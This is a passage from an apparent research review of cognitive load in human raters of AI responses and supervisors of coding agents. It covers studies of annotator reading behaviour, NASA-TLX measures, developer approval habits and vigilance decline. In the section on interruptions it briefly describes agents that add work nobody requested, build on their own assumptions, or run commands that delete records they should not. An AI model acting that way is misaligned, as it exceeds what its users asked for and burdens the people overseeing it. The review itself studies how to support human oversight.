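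- Unclear guidelines. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If the guidelines don't settle this, the rater has to.

### Recording how people read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* introduced PreferRead, a dataset that shows the rater's job in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 300 people online and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of responses. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. Items averaged 356 words, including the prompt, and the longest had 825.

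The researchers blurred all the text on the screen, and people moved the mouse over it to reveal the words. The software logged the mouse's position, so the researchers could work out what each person read, in what order and for how long. They counted a visit to the prompt or a response only if it lasted at least a second.

People re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they later chose in 38% of trials, the rejected response in 25% and the prompt in 26%. Most people who re-read anything looked at their chosen response last, perhaps as a final check. People also skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially one they rejected, which suggests they often decided before they finished reading.

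Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). People who agreed with each other re-read more often, but going back and forth between the two responses, which happened about 18% of the time, was more common among people who disagreed. Those who disagreed also took slightly longer paths through the text (an average of 2.56 moves between sections, against 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds a word, against 315). The difference in reading speed adds up to at most about six seconds over two responses of average length.

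Slow reading and long paths are records of what people did, and high load is only one possible cause. Someone may read slowly because the text is hard, because she is being careful, or because her mind has wandered. People may go back to check a decision or because they can't make one, which may be why re-reading and looping were related to agreement in opposite ways. PreferRead has no workload rating or secondary task, either of which could have helped to separate these explanations.

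The researchers also kept the amount of reading roughly equal, at an average of 300 to 350 words per item for each person, so the data aren't suited to comparing people with light and heavy workloads. Disagreement doesn't always mean that someone judged badly, because people may hesitate over two responses that are about equally good and then disagree. The blurred text probably made the task harder. In a pilot survey, 20 of 68 people mentioned the mouse tracking, and seven of them complained, mainly that it slowed their reading.

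In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, as they read and rated two responses one after the other and then picked the better one. Each person judged responses to 30 prompts and could skip up to 15 others that they felt unqualified to assess, which probably removed some of the most demanding items.

The 24 participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones and looked at the words in them more often, with differences of about 0.2 standard deviations. The "chosen" and "rejected" labels came from the original dataset, not from the participants' own choices. Word length can't explain the result, because the chosen responses had longer words. Response length might explain it, since the rejected responses were shorter and participants may have had more time to reread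 them. The researchers also recorded pupil size and skin conductance, which are more common measures of load, but they compared chosen and rejected responses only on reading times and fixations.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded 59 crowdworkers through their own webcams as they asked AI models questions and judged the answers. People tended to finish short responses quickly and revisit what they had read. The mouse followed the eyes closely on long responses, because people had to scroll, but the two were only weakly related on short ones. An employer who logs mouse movements on an ordinary screen would therefore learn little about how raters read short responses.

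That study was designed to predict which response people preferred. A model was right about 55% of the time from the text alone and 64% of the time with gaze and mouse data, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is useful for training AI models but makes load harder to measure. If reading behaviour partly reflects which response someone likes, a manager can't assume that an item is hard because someone looked at it for a long time.

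### Asking raters about their load

NASA-TLX is at least a questionnaire about load, and researchers have used versions of it in several annotation studies. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) asked people to label the emotions in Reddit comments. One group chose from 11 labels and another from 30. A third group chose from a shortlist that GPT-4 made for each comment by removing the unlikely labels from the list of 30. Each group had 29 people, who each labelled 50 comments and then rated their mental demand, effort, frustration and confidence.

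| | 11 labels | 30 labels | GPT-4 shortlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per comment | 18.0 | 25.0 | 17.4 |
| Agreement between annotators (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Comments where people felt restricted by the labels | 33.5% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

People reported more mental demand with 30 labels than with 11, but their ratings of effort and frustration did not differ significantly. The statistics are a little doubtful, because the researchers describe using a paired test on the ratings even though each group had different people.

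The study didn't measure accuracy, since nobody knows the right emotion labels for a Reddit comment. Agreement between raters is a poor substitute because it tends to rise when people have fewer options. GPT-4's shortlists contained 90% of the labels that people had picked from the full list, so they sometimes left out a label that people would have used. Raters might also accept whatever the shortlist suggests, which would look like low load and good agreement.

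*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying the load of people who rate AI answers. Six physicians judged answers that GPT-4, Llama or other physicians had written to 100 patient questions. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, up to six sentences per answer. At the end of the study, they answered questions about both methods that were based on NASA-TLX.

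On average, the physicians found rating whole answers easier and less mentally demanding than rating individual sentences. It also took them less time, 239 seconds per answer instead of 460. But they felt more successful and less discouraged when they rated sentences. They agreed more on whether answers were medically correct when they rated sentences (about 0.9, against 0.74 for whole answers), but far less on relevance (about 0.3, against 0.71).

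So physicians agreed more on one question and less on the other when they used the more demanding method, probably because they can check a fact in a single sentence but need the whole answer to judge whether it addresses the patient's question. The effect of load can't be separated from the effect of this change in the task, and the study measured agreement rather than accuracy. Ratings based on three sentences correlated at above 0.8 with ratings based on six, which suggests that raters could save work by rating fewer sentences.

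The number of responses seems to matter too, although the evidence comes from only three annotators. In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool made by their own company, StepFun. The annotators ranked four AI descriptions of images, edited one by hand, or used the tool to fix the first wrong word and let the model rewrite the rest. Their average workload on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.4 for ranking, 6.8 for editing and 3.1 for the tool. One annotator said that ranking "forced me to hold a very long context in mind". The median ranking took 336 seconds but the mean was 684, so a few hard items took far longer than the rest.

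GPT-5.5 and human evaluators compared the quality of the results only by choosing which they preferred. The study had three people and no known right answers, so it can't show whether a lower load improved anyone's judgment.

*Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (Tian, Mai and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy. Twelve Adobe employees wrote questions in English and matching database queries in SQL. They spent five minutes working by hand, five with ChatGPT and five with a new tool, SQLsynth, which drafts the query and the question and highlights places where they may not match. The participants were writing training data rather than rating AI output, but with either AI tool much of the work is checking drafts.

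| | By hand | ChatGPT | SQLsynth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs completed | 2.00 | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| Query failed or returned nothing | 29.2% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Question didn't match query | 5.2% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Correct | 65.6% | 72.9% | 95.6% |

Load was lowest with SQLsynth, and the three conditions differed significantly on all five of the NASA-TLX scales the researchers used. Lower load was probably not the main reason people were more accurate with SQLsynth. The tool generates its queries from the rules of SQL, so they are always valid, which accounts for 29 of the 30 percentage points by which it beat working by hand. Matching a question to its query depends more on the annotator's judgment, and the error rate there hardly changed.

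### Load as an explanation after the fact

Researchers sometimes bring up cognitive load only when a result disappoints them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to choose the way an RLHF algorithm assumes they do. Participants compared short paths through a simple delivery game rather than text. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50.

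One group learned to prefer the path with the higher partial return, the total points earned along it. Another learned to prefer the path with the lower regret, the number of points its decisions lost compared with the best possible play.

Suppose a vehicle is ten moves from its destination. On path A, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −1. On path B, it makes three moves straight towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. Path A has the higher partial return. But the vehicle now needs 13 more moves on A, so its best possible final score is −1 − 13 + 50 = 36, compared with −3 − 7 + 50 = 40 on B. If 40 was the best score available at the start, A has a regret of 4 and B has none, so B is the better path when judged by regret.

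Both kinds of training worked in the delivery game. The researchers then trained new groups in that game, with ten people in each condition, and had them judge paths in a different game set in space. People trained on partial return still followed their rule, but people trained on regret followed theirs no more closely than untrained people did.

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game imposed a high load that fatigued people. In support, they report that the regret group rated their own focus and their ability to follow the rule significantly lower than the partial return group did. They also suggest another explanation: untrained people's choices already fitted regret quite well, leaving little room for improvement.

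Nobody measured load during the training, and people can also lose focus because they are bored or confused. Dekker and Hollnagel object to a similar problem, in which a label such as "overload" replaces an explanation. An experiment could help decide between fatigue and the researchers' other explanation by giving half of the regret group a night's sleep before the new game. If that half then followed the rule better than the other half, fatigue would be the more likely cause. If sleep made no difference, the other explanation would be more plausible. A detection task during the training would show whether calculating regret left people with less spare capacity.

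### Does load make labels inconsistent?

Contradictory ratings might also be a sign of load. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many RLHF labels aren't real preferences, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion or make up an opinion on the spot. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, 29% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 15 points.

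Inconsistent annotators can change the labels that developers would train on. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful.

The flips show that the labels depend heavily on whose ratings are kept, but not that the new labels are better, because there are no right answers to compare them with. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also have flipped some labels. And someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the 13 points.

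Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical exchanges very different scores. They attributed 25 to having no opinion, 14 to opinions made up on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. But they based these classifications largely on the content of the exchange, which can't show how much cognitive load the person was under when rating it. For instance, they treated a greeting as something nobody has a real opinion on.

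They consider whether people weren't paying attention, but reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and that it varies with the wording and content of prompts. This is stronger evidence against inattention than against overload, because an overloaded rater may still pass an easy attention check, and load also varies with wording and content.

Load could plausibly produce contradictory ratings when the material is long or technical. A rater might read a whole response one time and stop halfway the next, or miss that two requests about reactors are effectively the same. Load could also explain a result in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), where annotators didn't notice that their preferences had been swapped, perhaps because they no longer remembered the responses well. It's just as possible that they had no strong preference to begin with. Unless the rater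 was tired or still thinking about the previous item, load is a poor explanation for the three scores for "Hello", because the exchange takes almost no mental effort to read.

Existing datasets can't settle this. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets seldom have the same person rate the same output twice. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found most methods sections didn't report how much annotators agreed with each other.

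In the missing experiment, raters would judge the same items twice, several days apart so that they are less likely to remember their first answers. Some items would appear among short, easy ones both times, and others among long, difficult ones with a tight deadline both times. The researchers would assign items to the two conditions at random and vary the order of easy and difficult blocks, so that changes over a session aren't mistaken for effects of load. They would use a detection task or a workload rating after each block to check whether the difficult blocks raised load.

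If load makes people inconsistent, the two scores for an item should differ more in the difficult blocks. If people have no real opinion, the scores should differ about as much in both kinds of block. The researchers would also need to compare average scores, because load might make raters more lenient without making them less consistent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in inconsistent pairs from 20% to 30%, they would need about 290 repeated items in each condition, and more if many of the items came from the same few raters.

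## How has load been measured in people who supervise AI agents?

Researchers have measured load mostly by survey. They have asked developers how demanding it is to supervise coding agents, and employees in large companies whether AI exhausts them. In a few small studies, people rated their load after each task. None of this work varied the number of agents people supervised to measure the effect on their load.

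### Interruptions and late consequences

An agent's supervisor has to remember more than a rater who compares two responses. The rater has nearly everything she needs on the screen and can forget both responses once she has chosen.

Suppose our reviewer asks an agent at 9:00 to move customer records to a new database, and has a second agent work on a login page while she waits. At 9:25 the first agent asks to run a command. She has to leave the login page, recall what the first agent should be doing and how far it has got, decide whether to allow the command, and find her place in the login page again. If the command deletes records it shouldn't, she may not find out for three weeks.

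Park and colleagues asked 19 developers to bring their own task, work on it with their usual agents for about 40 minutes and think aloud. While an agent worked, one developer planned the next job. Another said they might do other work or watch YouTube during the wait. Two people can therefore have very different loads while waiting for the same agent, and a log of the agent's activity wouldn't show the difference.

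The researchers also studied 102 Reddit threads about coding agents from the summer of 2026. They found three demands that came up at several stages of supervision: keeping the agent to what the developer intended, getting code that was well written as well as working, and understanding code that the developer hadn't written. An agent might misread the plan, add work nobody asked for and then build later fixes on its own assumptions. A gap that a minute of planning would have closed then becomes a long review. If our reviewer rates only the review, her manager may blame the review screen for a load that began with the plan. (The researchers chose threads with the most passages about supervision, so the threads can't show how common these demands are.)

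Supervisors of other systems face similar interruptions. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where one group of experts considered a person who remotely supervises a fleet of self-driving cars. The person doesn't watch continuously, but a car in a critical situation sends a request for help and the person has to switch from whatever else they are doing, so their load fluctuates. The group wanted the supervisor to know the vehicle's location, the reason for the request and the possible responses before taking over. A coding agent's approval request could supply the same kind of context. Another group listed cognitive load among the things to measure when evaluating oversight, though the report doesn't specify how to measure it.

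### The survey of 203 developers

*From Delegation to Action Approval* has the most detailed figures on how demanding developers find supervision. Wu and four colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026, recruiting them through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site for paid studies. Participants could receive six dollars.

The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. The first checks removed 122, including duplicates, incomplete answers and five from respondents that identified themselves as bots. They then removed 251 submissions from the LinkedIn group that had taken less than 13 minutes, because completion times in that group fell into two clusters, one much faster than the other. They checked 38 of the remaining 210 by hand and rejected seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

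This was probably necessary, but the time limit alone removed two-thirds of the LinkedIn responses that had passed the first checks. Some of these may have come from real developers in a hurry, who could well have been under the most load. The limit removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results were in the same direction in both groups, which is reassuring.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
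| --- | --- |
| Agents reduced their workload | 83% |
| Agents reduced the mental effort that tasks required | 72% |
| At least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding | 63% |
| Understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written was very or extremely demanding | 59% |
| Dealing with uncertainty about whether output was correct and complete was very or extremely demanding | 57% |
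| They sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long | 50% |

The researchers wrote their own questions, which they say were not validated psychological scales. It is not known what NASA-TLX score would correspond to "very demanding". People also rated each activity from memory, without recording how long they spent on it, so an activity rated extremely demanding might have taken only ten minutes a week.

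The survey asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions. About half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures are high partly because developers were counted if they did this for just one of seven types of action. Among all respondents, the share who did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, since a familiar, harmless command needs little scrutiny. But a team can't assume that someone who reads code carefully also reads approval requests carefully, so it should measure the two separately.

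Load was only weakly related to approving code without understanding it. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other things were somewhat more likely to say they approved such code (a rank correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's ranks). The correlation was 0.22 for handling approval requests and other interruptions, and the other eight activities showed no clear relationship. The direction is also unclear, because overload may lead developers to approve code they don't understand, or approving such code may make it harder for them to follow what their agents are doing later.

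### How can there be less work and more load?

The survey's answers fit together if agents take over the easier work. Here are three days our reviewer might have, using the measures of average and accumulated load from earlier:

| Day | Routine coding | Difficult work | Average load | Accumulated load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without agents | 5 hours at 40% | 3 hours at 80% | 55% | 4.4 hours |
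| With agents | None | 5 hours at 80% | 80% | 4.0 hours |
| With agents, and more work to fill the day | None | 8 hours at 80% | 80% | 6.4 hours |

If agents take over a programmer's five hours of routine coding but add two hours of difficult work reviewing what they wrote, she could truthfully say that her workload has fallen, even though every remaining hour is hard. If her manager then fills the three free hours with more reviews, her accumulated load ends up well above where it started. *From Delegation to Action Approval* relates this to *Ironies of automation* (1983), in which Bainbridge pointed out that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job.

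*Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this in daily work. 21 developers at two offices of the software company SAP filled in paper forms for four days in spring 2025. They recorded each task, its start and end times, whether they used generative AI, and their load on a scale from 1 to 7. The forms stayed in view on their desks as a reminder.

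Tasks with AI scored about one point higher than tasks without it, after the researchers adjusted for task length, broad task type and differences between people. Coding and other development tasks scored 0.6 points higher than collaboration and 1.4 points higher than other activities. Scores were about 0.4 points higher for each extra hour on a task. Yet the same developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort than working without it.

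Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that general opinions draw on the most memorable or recent experiences, while task ratings refer to a specific task. The two answers may also involve different comparisons. If a developer uses AI mainly for hard bugs, those bugs can be more demanding than the day's other tasks but less demanding than they would have been without AI. The developers chose when to use AI, though they had some encouragement to use it for at least an hour a day, and the statistical adjustment couldn't account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same type. So the one-point difference isn't good evidence that AI adds load. The developers also mostly used ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot at work, and the form didn't ask whether an agent was working independently, so some of these tasks may not have involved supervising agents.

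The developers also wore wristbands, which provided 11 measures of heart activity, sweating and skin temperature. Only the variability of skin temperature helped to explain the ratings, and it accounted for just 1.4% of their variation. This result was no longer significant when the researchers grouped the seven ratings into low, medium and high.

### "AI brain fry"

The largest survey covers office work in general. Researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US employees of large companies in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. They published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March.

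Researchers asked 1,488 people whether they had ever felt mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" that went beyond their capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI answered yes. People described this "brain fry", as the researchers call it, as a buzzing feeling or a mental fog in which they had trouble focusing and took longer to decide. ITPro gives rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software engineering and about 9% in management. These occupational rates may rest on small numbers, because 14% of 1,488 is only 208 people, and fewer if some respondents didn't use AI.

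Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that people whose AI work required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. This 14% is unrelated to the share of people with brain fry. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and the example of low oversight is letting an agent do administrative work. The comparison may therefore apply more to people who review output than to people who supervise several agents.

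The percentages are also hard to interpret. If they compare average ratings, they have the same problem as percentage comparisons of NASA-TLX scores, which lack a true zero.

People with brain fry also reported more mistakes. The Jerusalem Post gives the differences as 11% for minor errors and 39% for major ones, along with 33% more decision fatigue. Nobody checked these mistakes against people's actual work. Someone who remembers feeling mentally foggy during a week may also remember more mistakes from that week, or judge them more harshly. Rogelberg reports that 34% of people with brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

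Bedard, Kropp and colleagues write in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* that brain fry can increase errors and the intention to quit. A single survey can't establish that it causes either, because it records everything at once. Fatigue could come first, since a tired person may find that ordinary oversight takes more effort. A quarter with tight deadlines could also bring both more AI tools and more exhaustion. Bedard told Axios that the researchers had seen the problem in people regarded as high performers, who may take on more of every kind of work.

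The wording of the question makes this worse. It asks people whether AI caused their fatigue, so anyone who answers yes has already accepted the explanation the researchers want to test. It also asks whether they have *ever* felt this way, so someone who felt it once counts the same as someone who feels it daily. A better study would randomly assign people to light or heavy oversight on different days and ask how tired they were at the start and end of each day, without suggesting AI as the cause.

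BCG also has a commercial interest. Rogelberg reports that brain fry was less common when managers provided training and support, and that Bedard recommended redesigning roles and training employees to plan and prioritise. Consultancies sell help with this sort of change. The figures may still be right, but researchers without a commercial interest should repeat the survey before anyone uses it to set staffing levels.

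One of its findings seems to conflict with another theory of why AI tires people. According to Axios, brain fry can decrease when AI replaces routine or repetitive tasks. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, reports that psychologists warn the brain needs mindless tasks to recover. Both could be right, since our reviewer may well be less tired if she gives her routine coding to an agent and goes home early, but more tired if she spends those hours on more reviews. To test this, researchers would have to record what people do with the time they save.

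### Inspecting an agent's work in an experiment

Experiments can vary the conditions, although the existing ones are small. Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested *AgentStepper*, a tool that helps people find out what a coding agent did. An agent's raw log can run to hundreds of thousands of words and symbols. AgentStepper presents it as two side-by-side conversations, one between the agent program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools. It summarises each message in a sentence and shows how the code changed along the way.

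Twelve computer science students and PhD candidates took part. Six used AgentStepper and six read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor. They first had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which the agent got stuck repeating the same edit. Then, for each of two failed runs, they had 12 minutes to find the bug in the agent program that had caused the failure. After each task they filled in NASA-TLX without the physical demand scale. One member of the AgentStepper group already knew the agents in the last two tasks, so the researchers left that person's results out.

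| | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median score on the 14 questions | 64% | 67% |
| Found the first bug | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the second bug | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The AgentStepper group reported a lower workload throughout, but only three of the 15 comparisons (five scales for each of three tasks) were statistically significant. These were effort and self-rated performance on the questions, and frustration on one of the bugs. The difference in mental demand was not significant on any task.

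The frustration scores are the most striking result, but they are hard to interpret because most people with raw logs failed to find the bugs, and failing is frustrating however much mental capacity the work takes. The 14 questions are more informative. The two groups scored about the same on them, but the AgentStepper group reported less effort, as we would expect if the tool made the same work easier.

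Hutter and Pradel also report that the AgentStepper group was significantly better at finding both bugs, but the difference isn't statistically significant for either bug alone. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for one success in six against three in five. Participants studied finished runs, so they weren't interrupted by approval requests and didn't have to keep track of a second agent.

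### Is the job worth doing well?

Load is only part of what makes oversight hard. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

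Faas and colleagues didn't measure load, but their participants often checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, concentrate on borderline cases, or pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though the last approach would be a poor way to find errors. Checking everything left less than 15 seconds per answer, so the frustration may have come more from the time limit than from the checking. A longer session could have shown whether people still disliked checking every test with enough time to do it properly.

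Participants wanted to understand their role and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. Faas and colleagues relate these needs to SMART, a theory that good work requires stimulation, mastery, agency, contact with other people and tolerable demands. By this theory, a job with a comfortable load can still be a bad one. Someone who thinks her checks make no difference may stop checking. NASA-TLX has no question about whether the work seemed worthwhile, so a team that wants to measure motivation would have to add one.

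Load may also rise over time because overseers lose their skills. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight depends on, and that developers should give overseers' needs the same priority as agents' capabilities. If they are right, a code change that takes up half of our reviewer's capacity this year could take up more of it next year. A one-time survey can't detect this. A team could have the same people review comparable changes without AI every few months, and use a detection task to see whether the reviews leave them with less spare capacity than before.

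## Does a higher load make judgments less accurate?

A reviewer under a heavy load probably misses more bad changes than one with spare capacity. But the relation between load and accuracy could take several forms, and most studies can't distinguish between them.

### Four possible curves

Accuracy might fall steadily as load rises. This would fit Kahneman's model, in which effort falls further behind demand as a task gets harder. Accuracy might instead be highest at a moderate load (an inverted U). It might also hold steady until the person runs out of capacity and then drop sharply, as in Wickens's "red line" model. Or it might hardly change, because people compensate by trying harder or taking longer.

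Here is the share of seeded bad changes that our reviewer might catch under each of these (the numbers are invented):

| | Almost idle | Moderate load | Heavy load | Overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady fall | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Inverted U | 65% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Plateau, then collapse | 85% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Compensation | 85% | 85% | 85% | 80% |

Most experiments compare two levels of difficulty. If those are moderate and heavy, the first two curves both predict a drop of ten points, and the last two predict no drop. To separate all four curves, an experiment needs at least one very easy condition and one nearly impossible condition.

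Babaei and colleagues report that most human-computer interaction papers that use mental workload assume the inverted U, in which people perform best at moderate load. This resembles the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old idea in psychology about arousal and performance. Unless researchers measure load separately, the inverted U can fit almost any result, because reviewers' poor performance can be blamed on either too much work or too little.

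A single curve may not describe how load affects accuracy. Babaei and colleagues cite Howard and colleagues (2020), who found that people cope differently when they get an extra task than when the same task becomes harder. A reviewer who has to watch a second agent might check the first one less often, whereas a reviewer with a harder code change might just read more slowly. Only checking less often would necessarily lead to missed errors.

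Even a clear correlation between load and mistakes doesn't show which caused which. In *The Effect of Performance Failure and Task Demand*, Hancock (1989) gave people a PC flight simulation with two levels of demand, without telling them the levels existed. People could tell the levels apart even while they kept failing, but the workload also seemed higher to them when they failed than when they succeeded. As with Casper's false feedback, some reviewers might report a heavy load because they know they did badly. It is safer to vary how demanding the work is, assign people to the levels at random, and check whether accuracy changes.

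### Time on watch

The oldest evidence is about how accuracy changes with time spent watching. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended half-hour shifts for this kind of work.

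Researchers have since found this vigilance decrement in many laboratory tasks, but have seldom looked for it in real jobs. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of it in the Medline database and only four of people at work. The wartime radar study found a clear decline. A later radar study and one of airport baggage screeners found no decline, and a study of mammogram readers in Norway found a small decline.

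They then did a much larger study in England, where two experts independently examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to call her back for further tests. The researchers had time-stamped decisions by 360 experts on nearly 1.1 million women, so they could count how many cases an expert had read since the last break of at least 20 minutes.

| Cases since last break | Women called back | Average seconds per case |
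| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 |

The experts got faster and called back fewer women, but their cancer detection rate did not change significantly. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last rows would be 28,400 call-backs. In an earlier pilot with seven readers, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues also saw call-backs fall soon after a break (*The time course of cancer detection performance*).

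The data came from a trial in which the two experts read the list in opposite orders for half of the women. Call-backs fell over time for both experts, which is evidence against the explanation that cases were easier at the end of each session. Call-backs also fell in sessions of every length, so the pattern isn't just a result of fast, lenient readers working longer.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues call this an improvement in accuracy, and it was one for the women who avoided unnecessary tests. The experts had become more reluctant to call women back, but they do not seem to have become more skilled, since their criterion rose while their sensitivity, d′, stayed about the same. Their reluctance apparently did little harm, because at the start of a session they were calling back many women with very faint signs, few of whom had cancer.

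The number of cancers found did not change significantly, but it may still have fallen slightly. The researchers estimated that every five extra cases multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998. Over 100 cases this compounds to a fall of about 4%, with a margin of error from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. In the Norwegian study, which covered 610,104 women, the fall over the first 100 cases was 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues may be right to suggest that the fall was larger in Norway because readers there started with a different criterion, but the two results are so close that there may be no real difference between them.

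The trial behind the English data doesn't rule out a small loss either. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) sets out the plan for the trial, which tested whether two experts would find more cancers if one read the list in reverse, so that they wouldn't both be at their worst for the same women. Reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found. But the typical list had only 35 women, and the trial was designed to detect an extra 0.5 cancers per 1,000 women. The Norwegian decline was 0.2 per 1,000 over 100 cases, too small for such a trial to detect.

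### Who sets the pace?

Mackworth's observers got clearly worse within half an hour, while mammogram readers worked for an hour or two with little or no loss of accuracy. The most convincing explanation is that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, whereas Mackworth's observers had to notice the jump of a clock hand as it happened. The mammogram readers could also take a break when they wanted.

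A re-analysis of older laboratory studies fits this explanation. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) uses six studies in which medical readers examined test sets to calculate how performance changed from the start of a session to the end. It combines two similar studies, which leaves five data sets. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with an asterisk where they were statistically significant.

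| Images | Cases per session | Abnormal cases found | Normal cases cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms | 27 | +15* | +8* |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 | +7 |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 | +27* |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | +5 |
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41* | +3 |

The very large drop for CT scans came from the only study in which the images scrolled past at a fixed speed. That study also had one of the two longest sessions and the most images per case, so the fixed speed can't explain the whole drop. However, the chest X-ray sessions had just as many cases and a far smaller drop. The original researchers designed these studies for other purposes, and the re-analysis did not correct for testing so many differences at once.

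There is similar evidence from airports. The 2024 paper describes a study of 22 baggage screeners whose detection hardly declined over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but did decline when they arrived quickly. (This may be the same study that CASRA describes.)

By this reasoning, a rater who compares two responses at her own pace is in roughly the same position as a mammogram reader. Someone who watches an agent work and has to step in before it does something harmful is closer to Mackworth's observers. If the agent stops and waits for approval, that person's job becomes more like the rater's, unless the request is approved automatically after thirty seconds.

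The mammogram results may also make long sessions look better than they are. An expert who feels her concentration slipping can stop before she starts to miss things, so people who felt able to go on read a disproportionate share of the cases late in a session. Comparing sessions of the same length doesn't remove this problem, because nobody knows how well the experts who stopped would have done had they continued. A rater with a fixed quota of 200 items can't stop early. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that their results apply to other kinds of work.

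Time on watch is an uncertain measure of load. Researchers have attributed the vigilance decrement both to overload, because constant watching is hard work, and to underload, because it is dull. The English study recorded how long each case took but not how demanding the experts found it. An expert who spends 55 seconds on a case instead of 74 may be under less load or working faster under the same load.

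### What fell from 78% to 66%?

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), a recent machine-learning paper, uses a much steeper decline. It presents a system that gives fewer cases to an expert who is getting tired. Most of the tests used simulated experts, but one used a curve from real mammogram readers, whose "recall" fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

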